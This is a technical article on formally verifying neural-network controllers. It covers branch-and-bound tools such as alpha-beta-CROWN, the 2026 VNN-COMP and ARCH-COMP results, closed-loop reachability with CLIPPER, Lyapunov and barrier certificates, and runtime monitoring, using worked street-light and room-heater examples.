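Both a and b peak at 0.25 when their respective weighted sums, z0 and z1, are zero, and they shrink as those sums move away from zero. Over the whole box, z0 runs from −1.3 to 2.8, so a is at least 0.054. The range of z1, from −1.1 to 3.1, includes zero, so b can be 0.25. The slope is therefore at most −2.72 × 0.054 + 0.6 × 0.25 ≈ +0.003. This bound doesn't rule out a positive slope, so the verifier has to split the box.

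| Region | Smallest a | Largest b | Upper bound on dy/dm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 0.054 | 0.250 | +0.003 | split on p |
| p up to 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.250 | −0.094 | proved |
| p from 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.250 | +0.003 | split on m |
| p from 0.5, m up to 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.250 | −0.136 | proved |
| p and m both from 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.238 | −0.004 | proved |

Three boxes cover every input, and each has a negative bound on the slope, so the property holds. The last bound is close to zero because the interval calculation combines the smallest a with the largest b, which occur at different inputs. At p = m = 1 and l = r = 0, where a is smallest, the actual slope is about −0.122.

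Alpha-beta-CROWN can do this without anyone differentiating by hand. Li and colleagues explain that the tool adds the chain-rule steps to the network's calculation and bounds the result like any other output.

For a network with many inputs, a poor rule for choosing which input range to cut can waste thousands of splits on inputs that barely matter. A simple rule is to halve the widest range. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cut the input with the highest product. In the P1 bound above, the product is 0.171 for p and 0.085 for r, so a verifier that still needed to split would cut p. Some waste is tolerable on a graphics processor (GPU), which can bound tens of thousands of regions at once.

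Splitting input ranges works well when there are few inputs, as in most controllers. An image has thousands, and halving the range of one pixel achieves little. Verifiers for large ReLU networks therefore split on neurons instead, treating "off" and "on" as separate cases. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to the technique that feeds these case assumptions back into the linear bounds. Only undecided neurons, which could be either on or off for the inputs being checked, need splitting. One benchmark in the 2026 contest uses a network rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

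Neuron splitting can be complete for ReLU networks because there are finitely many on/off patterns, and a linear program can decide whether the property holds under each one. Input splitting will prove a property that holds by any positive margin once the boxes are small enough, but it may never end if the worst input lies exactly on the threshold.

In a typical run, alpha-beta-CROWN first looks for a counterexample by taking many candidate inputs and nudging each towards a violation, while keeping it inside the permitted region. If that fails, it computes one round of bounds without splitting the region. If those bounds are inconclusive, it starts branch and bound, and keeps looking for counterexamples in the smaller boxes. This order makes sense because an easy violation takes a fraction of a second to find, while a proof may take hours.

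### Counterexamples that never happen

Some counterexamples are spurious, and they come from two sources that need different remedies.

Loose bounds are one source of false alarms. A poorly designed tool might report the interval result for P1 as a violation, although no input brings L down to 0.3996. Tighter bounds or more splitting remove this kind of false alarm.

The other source is a missing assumption, as when P2 fails at p = 0 and r = 1. The network does violate P2 at that point, so splitting cannot remove the counterexample, and only adding assumption A does.

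Alpha-beta-CROWN works on boxes, and the inputs allowed by A ("if p = 0, then r = 0") don't form a box. On the real device p is either 0 or 1, so two boxes cover the allowed inputs. One is the single point p = 0, r = 0, where L = 0.427. The other has p = 1 and r anywhere from 0 to 1, and plain interval arithmetic gives L ≥ 0.451 there. P2 therefore also holds for a radio that can report any signal strength.

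Adding an assumption can remove any counterexample, even a real one. Assumption A is acceptable only because the device's program enforces it. If the program instead passed an old signal to the network, the counterexample would be real, and the lamp would stay off while someone walked past.

### What the 2026 contest solved

Results from the verification contest, VNN-COMP, are the best public evidence of what these tools can do. Each test, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Teams choose among cloud computers of equal cost and set their own tool's parameters. Tools get no extra points for speed. A benchmark is a set of related instances. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others are scored in proportion to their points. The regular track contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with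 a total of 3,373 instances.

Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
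| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2026 competition, settling 94% of the instances. It had also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in 2026, but the scores don't suggest that this gave it an advantage. Vibecheck did slightly better on those seven, and alpha-beta-CROWN scored the full 100 on each of the other seventeen.

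Vibecheck is a newcomer that two developers built over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines several known methods, including linear bounds, MILP and GPU-based branch and bound. It finished second with no penalised answers, which is remarkable because one wrong sign in this kind of software can produce false proofs.

Penalties cover missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so a penalty does not always indicate a false proof. The tool's developer attributes Agate's penalties to a last-minute bug in the step that writes out counterexamples. But a false proof receives no penalty if nobody finds a counterexample.

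On the vision-transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN for 123. ACT may be good at these instances, but the benchmark's designers removed most instances with counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

Independent proof checking would settle such cases. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present a separate program that checks a verifier's proof, and a proof that the checker is sound. The checker relies on the Farkas lemma, which lets you show that linear constraints contradict each other by multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding the results. For instance, adding x ≤ 1 to −x ≤ −2, with both multipliers equal to 1, gives 0 ≤ −1. Checking such a sum is far easier than finding the multipliers. The contest's organisers list such proofs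 as a long-term goal but don't yet require them.

Several benchmarks concern control. The table shows how many instances four of the tools each solved, by proof or by counterexample. The last two benchmarks belong to the contest's smaller extended track.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 177 |
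| cersyve (safety certificates) | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 9 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not listed | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 19 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Verifiers have become much faster on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft which way to turn, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Early verifiers took seconds to days per property, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per instance. In the monotonic version, all 50 answers were counterexamples, so controllers in general can't be expected to respond monotonically, as the street light does to more motion.

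The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU networks include a model of the controlled system's motion, so an open-loop tool can answer a question about the closed loop. Small networks can still be hard to verify. LSNC-ReLU has 275 parameters, but only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved more than nine of its 80 instances. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties let only a single pixel change. The difficulty depends on the size of the network, the size of the input region, and how close the network comes to violating the property.

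The networks in the traffic-sign recognition benchmark restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 instances, and alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them.

### Choosing a tool, and what "unknown" means

For a controller like the street light's, with a few dozen possible inputs, the right way to check the network is to run it on every input. A verifier becomes worthwhile when at least one reading is continuous.

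The choice of tool also depends on the network's activation function. Bright and nnenum are built for ReLU networks, so they don't suit the street light, but alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT both accept the squashing function in its network. It makes sense to use both because they compute bounds differently, so if both prove a property, a bug in one of them is less likely to be the reason. PyRAT uses zonotopes, many-sided shapes that preserve links between neurons, as CROWN's lines do. Licences may also determine the choice, since PyRAT is closed-source with a free academic licence, NNV and CORA need MATLAB, and n2v is fully open-source.

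A user should also check whether a tool's positive result is a proof. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples and optimisation, and its developer describes its positive answers as high-confidence but unsound. NNV and n2v offer a mode for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A small controller can be verified without either compromise.

"Unknown" and a timeout both mean that the tool has found neither a proof nor a counterexample, and neither result is even weak evidence that the property holds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, left undecided 94 of the 186 instances for ACAS Xu, a system meant to keep aircraft apart. Stronger tools later proved 85 of those properties and refuted the other nine. An engineer who had read "unknown" as "probably fine" would have been wrong about one time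 in ten.

When branch and bound runs out of time, the boxes it has not settled are informative. If they all lie in a part of the input space that the device can't reach, the specification probably lacks an assumption. If they shrink steadily, a longer run may settle them. If they cluster around ordinary readings, such as dusk with somebody walking past, the engineer should run the network on many inputs there and check how close L comes to the threshold. The properties are already proved for the settled boxes, so the engineer can rely on a requirement limited to the readings in those boxes.

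## Checking the controller together with what it controls

The street light's network can satisfy P1 and P2 and still make the lamp flicker. Suppose the street is dark and empty, and a neighbouring light keeps sending 0.5. The lamp value is 0.402, so the lamp comes on dim. If its glow reaches the light's own sensor and raises l from 0 to 0.5, the lamp value drops to 0.373 and the lamp goes off. The sensor then reads 0 again, the lamp comes back on, and the cycle repeats for as long as the light receives the signal. This is plausible on a real device, because the functional test in Nascimento's thesis requires a light to detect the brightness after switching its lamp on.

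When nobody is about, a neural network controlling a street lamp can reasonably keep the lamp dim in the dark and off at dusk. But if the lamp's own light makes its sensor read dark as dusk, the network turns the lamp off, the sensor reads dark again, and the lamp flickers. The flicker appears only when the model includes the lamp's effect on its own sensor. Closed-loop verification includes such effects, proving a property of the network and its surroundings as they affect each other over time.

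### A model of the loop

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the loop with a rule that computes the next state from the current one:

x_{t+1} = x_t + δ(F(x_t) + B·u(x_t) + ε_t)

- x_t is the state at step t, such as a room's temperature or a robot's position and speed.
- u is the neural network, and B converts its output into an effect on the state.
- F describes how the state changes without the controller. Together, F and B make up the dynamics.
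- ε_t is a disturbance, such as a draught, which can take any value in a stated set.
- δ is the length of a time step, and the horizon T is the number of steps.

The requirement is a reach-avoid property, which specifies a set of permitted starting states, a goal set to reach by step T and a forbidden set to avoid. Either the goal set or the forbidden set can be left out.

An invented room heater shows how this works. The state is the temperature in °C, one step lasts ten minutes, and it is 10 °C outside. In each step the room loses a tenth of its temperature difference from the outside. The network has a single ReLU neuron, u = ReLU(22 − x), and the radiator adds 0.5 degrees for each unit of u. Without disturbances, the rule becomes

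x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 1 + 0.5u(x_t).

The requirement is that a room starting anywhere from 19 to 21 °C stays between 18.5 and 21.5 °C.

An open-loop verifier could prove that this network never gives less heat to a colder room and gives none at 22 °C or above. Both properties would still hold with a radiator four times as powerful, because the network would be the same. But a room at 19 °C would then warm to 0.9 × 19 + 1 + 2 × 3 = 24.1 °C in one step.

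### Following a set of states

For each time step, reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in. It bounds the neural network's outputs over the current set, uses those bounds to compute a set containing every possible next state, and repeats the process from that new set. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the system cannot reach one by the last step analyzed.

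The simplest version uses intervals. For the room with the original radiator, they give the following ranges.

| Step | Range of u used | Computed temperature | True temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 19 to 21 | 19 to 21 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 18.6 to 21.4 | 19.6 to 20.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 18.04 to 21.96 | 19.84 to 20.16 |

The room easily meets the requirement, but the analysis can't prove it at step 2. The intervals combine the highest room temperature with the most heat, although the network gives the most heat when the room is coldest. As a result, at each step the computed range grows by a factor of 1.4 while the true range shrinks to 0.4 of its width.

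The remedy is to record how the quantities depend on each other. Write the starting temperature as 20 + a, with a between −1 and 1. The network's output is then 2 − a, and the next temperature is

0.9(20 + a) + 1 + 0.5(2 − a) = 20 + 0.4a.

After two steps it is 20 + 0.16a, which gives the true range.

A verifier may also need to track how the temperatures at different steps are related. Suppose the temperature must not change by more than half a degree between steps 1 and 2. The actual change is −0.24a, so it is never more than 0.24 degrees. A verifier that stores only the true temperature range at each step has to allow for a change from 19.6 to 20.16, or 0.56 degrees, so it can't prove the requirement.

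Wrapping is a further source of error when there are two or more state variables. If the dynamics turn a square set of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. If a verifier draws a new box after each such turn, its box is 16 times as wide as the original square after eight turns, although the true set is back where it started.

Splitting the starting range helps for short horizons. If the verifier cuts it at 20 °C, plain intervals give 18.94 to 20.90 for the lower half and 19.10 to 21.06 for the upper half at step 2, which proves the requirement up to that step. But the number of pieces needed roughly doubles with every two further steps, so a full day of 144 steps would need more than 10^20. A better description of the set therefore helps far more than extra computing power.

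### Ways of describing the set

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of arrows, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The expression 20 + 0.4a describes a zonotope with one arrow. Rotating a zonotope only rotates its arrows, so linear dynamics cause no wrapping. Curved functions are harder to handle because the tool must add arrows to cover the approximation error and eventually merge some of them to keep the calculation manageable. The tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the multipliers, so they can describe curved sets.

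A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for the remaining error. It works well for smooth physical motion, but the error interval can grow over many steps.

Polyhedral enclosures bound the dynamics rather than the set of states. The tool lays a grid over the possible states, computes a lower and an upper value of the dynamics function at each grid point, and joins these values with flat faces. A finer grid gives a tighter enclosure.

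No single description suits every part of the loop. Linear bounds handle large networks well, while Taylor models were developed for physical motion. A tool that analyses the network and the physical motion separately has to translate between descriptions, and the translation can lose the links that the room example depended on.

### Splitting states in the middle of a run

Akinwande and colleagues built CLIPPER to keep those links. It copies the network and the dynamics once per time step and joins the copies into one long calculation. It then replaces each polyhedral enclosure with one flat lower bound and one flat upper bound, so linear relaxation can treat the dynamics as another layer of the network.

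CLIPPER first computes a box of states for each step. If a box is too large to prove the requirement, the tool traces linear bounds from that step back towards the start, which restores the links between steps. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem in one of two ways:

- **It can split a state at any step.** For the room, it might consider separately the runs that are below and above 20 °C at step 1, and recompute all later bounds for each case.
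- **It can split a neuron at any step,** as open-loop verifiers do within a single decision.

CLIPPER chooses a split by estimating how much each one would improve the final bound. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, converted to discrete time. The table gives times in seconds. A dash means the tool reached no result, and "n/s" means it did not support the problem. A dagger marks requirements that are false in the discrete version, where the time given is for computing the reachable sets.

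| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 | 111.0 |
| TORA 1 (cart on a spring) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562.0 | 984.0 |
| TORA 2 † | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | n/s | n/s |
| TORA 3 † | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | n/s | n/s |
| Unicycle (simple car) | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 |
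| Single pendulum † | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane † | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – | n/s | n/s |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | n/s | n/s |
| Quadrotor | – | – | – | – | n/s | n/s |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – | n/s | n/s |
| Navigation, standard | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – | n/s | n/s |
| Navigation, robust | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | n/s | n/s |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems and CORA solved eight. These counts include problems whose requirements are false; CLIPPER proved six requirements and CORA proved five. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems, where the set of states rotates with the vehicle's heading. CLIPPER stores sets as boxes, which overestimate a rotated set (the wrapping effect), so it has to split more on these problems.

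Splitting intermediate states seems to help. With the number of pieces fixed at 96, it gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states, but took 15 to 25% more time. The benefit of splitting neurons is unproven, because CLIPPER never split any on these problems. In its first pass over the unicycle, only seven of the network's 500 neurons were undecided, and most of the error came from the dynamics.

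CLIPPER has also helped verify a much larger network, a braking controller that uses camera images. An earlier method had left 3,868 of 10,000 regions of distance and speed undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of those safe, leaving more than a quarter of all the regions undecided.

### What the 2026 tools can prove

The yearly ARCH-COMP event tests closed-loop verifiers in continuous time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which four tools ran on the same server. CORA proved 14 of its 23 instances, refuted 7 and left 2 unknown. CROWN-Reach, which combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the dynamics, proved 14 of 22, refuted 7 and left 1 unknown. JuliaReach proved 11 of 17, refuted 4 and left 2 unknown. Immrax has results for only 6 instances, 4 marked as proved and 2 as refuted.

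The next table shows some of these results. Each number is a proof time in seconds, and a dash means the tool's results do not include that instance.

| Instance | Hidden layers × neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 × 20 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA 1 | 3 × 100 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| Unicycle | 1 × 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
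| Single pendulum | 2 × 25 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | refuted |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard | 2 × 64 | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust | 2 × 64 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |

The entry is "unclear" because the report lists immrax's result for attitude control as a refutation, but its text describes the result as a proof.

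No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Open-loop tools handle far larger ones, but closed-loop tools have to carry their errors from step to step. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the network acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers ten seconds, or 500 decisions. A "verified" label means little without the set of starting states, because some proofs cover only a small part of the original set. CORA proved the CartPole requirement only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or under 3% of its volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor requirement only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the volume.

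In the docking problem, CORA's simulated runs looked stable while its computed set grew out of control. This suggests that the bounds were loose, but it doesn't prove that the controller is safe. Refutations are more dependable. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one violates the requirement, it encloses that run to rule out numerical error as the cause.

The verification result can depend on how the model treats time. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the single-pendulum requirement for a network that updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Immrax, which modelled the network as responding continuously, found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues also found one after replacing the continuous motion with discrete steps. The requirements for TORA 2 and 3 are also false in the discrete versions, although all four ARCH-COMP tools proved them for the continuous-time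 versions. Most city devices read their sensors at intervals while the world moves continuously, so their models should combine periodic readings with continuous motion.

For the same reason, CLIPPER's lead shows that it is strong in discrete time, but not that it is the best tool for a physical device. CROWN-Reach solved only four of the 12 discrete problems, after Akinwande and colleagues had replaced the part that handles continuous motion. In ARCH-COMP, CROWN-Reach settled all but one of its instances.

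### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The two navigation controllers are the same size and have the same task, steering a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning. The other was trained on small sets of states instead of single states, so that nearby states would lead to similar actions. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

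Other tools also did better on the robust controller, though by different amounts. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one, and ran six times faster on the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. For a team that is free to retrain its network, training for robustness may be the easiest improvement available.

However, a controller described as robust can still fail verification. In the double-pendulum problem, three tools refuted the requirement for the "more robust" controller, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the "less robust" controller met its requirement. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the more robust controller had to stay within tighter limits.

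### Certificates for unlimited time

A heater runs all winter, so a proof that covers five seconds or even a day isn't enough. A certificate can remove the time limit. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a certificate as a function of the state that meets certain conditions. These conditions are chosen so that any function meeting them proves the requirement. They concern a single step or moment but apply to every state in a region, so the argument can be repeated forever.

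A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a resting state x*. It works like a measure of stored energy that keeps falling. If g(x) is the next state after x, the conditions in discrete time are

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ > 0.

These conditions must hold on a region that the system never leaves. For the room, V(x) = |x − 20| works. Between 18.5 and 21.5 °C the next temperature is 20 + 0.4(x − 20), so V falls to 0.4 of its value at each step and κ = 0.6. This single calculation shows that a room that starts in this range stays in it forever and approaches 20 °C, without computing a reachable set for every step.

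The same function can be used to calculate how large a disturbance can be without pushing the room's temperature out of range. Li and colleagues give a condition which, for the room, means that the system stays in the region V ≤ ρ if a disturbance adds at most ν to V in each step and ν/κ ≤ ρ. Here κ = 0.6 and ρ = 1.5, so ν can be up to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Draughts and crowds can therefore shift the temperature by up to 0.9 degrees every ten minutes and it will stay in range.

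A barrier function h proves that a system stays safe without showing that it settles. The safe set consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0. If the state changes continuously at the rate f(x), the condition is

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −αh(x) for some α > 0 and every x in the safe set.

The left side is the rate at which h changes. It may be negative inside the safe set but not at the edge, where h = 0, so the system can't leave the set. If the room's controller acted continuously, the temperature would change at the rate −0.6(x − 20) per ten minutes. For h(x) = 2.25 − (x − 20)², which is positive between 18.5 and 21.5 °C, the left side would then equal 1.2(x − 20)². This is never negative, so the condition holds.

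Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN can check these conditions when V, h and the controller are all neural networks. The drone-stability benchmark in the 2026 verification contest is one such check. These tools work on boxes, but a region such as V ≤ ρ usually has curved edges. Requiring V to fall everywhere in the surrounding box would often fail at points outside the region, where the condition isn't needed. Li and colleagues instead use the verifier to prove that, for every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box.

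V and its decrease also both shrink to zero at the resting state, so even tiny errors in the bounds matter there. In continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around that state. The proof then shows that the system enters this region and stays in it, which is enough for a heater.

### Learning a certificate

Engineers traditionally designed certificates by hand, often from the physics of the system. Abate's approach trains a neural network to be the certificate, in a loop:

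1. Sample some states and train the certificate to meet the conditions at those states.
2. Ask an SMT solver, which has the full model of the system, for any state that breaks a condition.
3. If there is one, add it to the training data and repeat. If the solver proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

The final proof doesn't depend on how good the training was, because the solver checks every state. The loop can also train the controller alongside the certificate.

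Training on counterexamples may never finish, though, and Li and colleagues warn that it typically needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They recommend certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds directly. This method divides the region into boxes, and the verifier computes a lower bound for each on the margin by which the condition holds. A negative bound counts as a training error, which ordinary gradient methods can reduce because the bound depends smoothly enough on the weights. The method splits boxes whose bounds stay negative. On a two-dimensional quadrotor, certified training gave a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

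### Proving a rule first, then the network

Another way to prove safety over unlimited time starts with a rule for safe control, called a control envelope, that allows many actions in each state. The engineer proves that any controller obeying the rule is safe, then verifies that the network obeys it.

The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a deliberately simple example. A car is at position p and must keep p > 0. Its controller chooses the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The safety claim is

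T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T})\*] p > 0

From left to right, the formula describes a car that starts at a positive position. The controller picks any velocity (v := \*), and a test allows only those that would leave the car at a positive position after T seconds. The clock resets, and the car moves at velocity v for at most T seconds. The final star repeats these steps any number of times, and the square brackets mean that p > 0 holds after every possible run.

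The proof is by induction. If p > 0 before a cycle and the chosen velocity passes the test, then p > 0 throughout the cycle and at the start of the next one. With T = 0.5 seconds and p = 2 metres, for example, any velocity above −4 metres per second is allowed. What remains to be proved about the network is

p > 0 → p + Tv > 0,

where v is now the network's output. This is an ordinary open-loop property with no mention of time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove that the step is valid in general: if the network obeys the envelope in every state that the safety proof covers, the whole system inherits the guarantee for unlimited time.

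Realistic envelopes are harder to check because most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that breaks a polynomial condition into linear queries and combines the answers, though it handles only ReLU networks. They used it to prove some aircraft collision-avoidance scenarios safe for unlimited time and to map the unsafe states in others.

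Prebet and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained to drive on a simulated highway and found many counterexamples. They also found that the simulator didn't match its written specification, so a network trained in it had learned to drive under different rules from those used in the proof.

### Choosing a method

A bounded-horizon proof suits a task that ends, such as a delivery robot's trip to its charger. It requires a model of the dynamics and a starting set, but not an understanding of why the controller works. When the proof fails, the computed set has usually grown until it touches the forbidden set. If simulated runs stay close together while the set grows, a better set description or more splitting may help. Runs that spread out or head for the forbidden set suggest a real fault. The proof doesn't cover what happens after the last step, so a room that is slowly overheating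 can pass a one-hour check.

For a device that runs indefinitely, such as a heater or traffic signal, a certificate or an envelope is worth the extra work, but a failed check is easy to misread. A counterexample to a certificate is a state where the function breaks its conditions, and the device may still be safe there. If somebody had tried V(x) = |x − 19| for the room, the check would fail at 19 °C even though the heater is fine, because the next temperature is 19.6 °C and V rises from 0 to 0.6. By contrast, with the oversized radiator, the room's resting temperature is about 21.4 °C and small deviations from it grow by 10% per step. No Lyapunov function exists there, so a training loop would search for one forever. Running the model from the reported counterexample is a quick way to tell these cases apart. Similarly, a network that leaves an envelope may still be safe if the envelope is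 stricter than necessary.

Searching for violations is the sensible first step, and sometimes the only practical one when the system is too large for a proof. Random simulation may miss faults that build up slowly. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) looks for sequences of control decisions that are harmless one by one but dangerous together. It analyses ordinary control programs, where a program with three branches has about 3.5 billion possible paths over 20 steps. It computes bounds for groups of paths, discards the groups that are certain to be safe, and searches the rest, starting with those most likely to break the requirement. On a water tank and a car engine, this sped up the search by up to 98%.

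Engineers should replay any violation found this way on the device or a detailed simulator, since it may come from an error in the model. If the search finds no violation within its time limit, one may still exist, unless the bounds have discarded every group of paths. In that case, the search is a bounded-horizon proof.

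## When the surroundings change or the controller is retrained

A proof about a controller applies only to a particular network, model of the surroundings and set of assumptions. It holds as long as the surroundings stay within the assumed range. Outside that range the device may still be safe, but the proof no longer applies. If someone alters the network, the proof doesn't cover the new controller, even if nothing else has changed.

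### Proving a requirement for a range of surroundings

The room heater's model fixed the outside temperature at 10 °C. With w for the outside temperature, the rule becomes

x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.1w + 0.5u(x_t),

which equals 0.4x_t + 11 + 0.1w for any room below 22 °C. A room between 18.5 and 21.5 °C now stays in that range as long as w is between 1 and 19 °C. At w = 1, a room at 18.5 °C stays at exactly 18.5 °C, and at w = 19 a room at 21.5 °C does the same. At w = −5 the room settles at 17.5 °C, so the requirement is false there and no verifier can prove it.

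A verifier can treat w as an extra state variable that never changes (w_{t+1} = w_t), or as a disturbance that can take any value in the range at every step. The choice can determine whether a requirement holds. Suppose the room starts at exactly 20 °C, w is between 5 and 15 °C, and the room's temperature must not change by more than half a degree between steps 1 and 2. If w is unknown but constant, the change is 0.04(w − 10), which is at most 0.2 degrees. If w can jump from 5 to 15 °C within ten minutes, the change can reach 0.8 degrees and the requirement fails. Real weather changes gradually, and if w can move by at most 1 degree per step, the largest change is 0.3 degrees and the requirement holds.

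Parameters that multiply the state are harder to handle. If the room's rate of heat loss is uncertain, the model contains the product of that rate and the temperature, so it is no longer linear. Each uncertain parameter also adds a dimension that the verifier may have to split. Splitting the ranges of three parameters into ten pieces each gives 1,000 cases.

### What samples can and cannot guarantee

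*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a formula for cases where nobody can name a firm range but the engineer can collect many runs. It uses N independent runs whose starting states come from the conditions the device will meet in use. If k of the runs fail, a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution describes the probability that a new run is safe. With no failures, the lower limit at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/N), so 300 safe runs support a safety rate of at least 99.0%. Three failures in 300 lower that limit to about 97.4%.

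This describes only the share of runs that are safe, so the device could still fail every time at a particular street corner. It also covers one run at a time. If the device has an independent 1% chance of failing each night, the chance of at least one failure in 100 nights is 63%. It applies only to runs drawn from the same conditions as the sample.

Sampling can also replace part of a proof. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) consider a system whose dynamics are not known exactly. They bound the dynamics at each step using conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to calculate an interval likely to contain the next error. Reachability analysis then checks every behaviour within those bounds, but the bounds hold only with a stated probability.

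A certificate's conditions can also fail at states that were not sampled. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that enforces the conditions only at sampled states. With high confidence, they then hold everywhere except in a region whose volume shrinks as the sample grows. Even if that region is tiny, the device may often operate in it.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether a specification or an environment assumption still holds. For the street light's assumption A, it is a single test that raises an alarm if p = 0 and r is not 0. For the heater, it can read an outdoor thermometer and raise an alarm when w leaves the range from 1 to 19 °C.

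Some assumptions have no sensor of their own, so the monitor can detect a violation only from its effects. Suppose somebody opens a window and the room starts losing three tenths of its temperature difference with the outside per step instead of one tenth. A room at 20 °C drops to 18 °C in one step, although the model predicted 20 °C. The 2-degree error exceeds the 0.9 degrees that the certificate allows, so the monitor raises an alarm, but the room is already too cold. A contact switch on the window would have given the warning ten minutes earlier.

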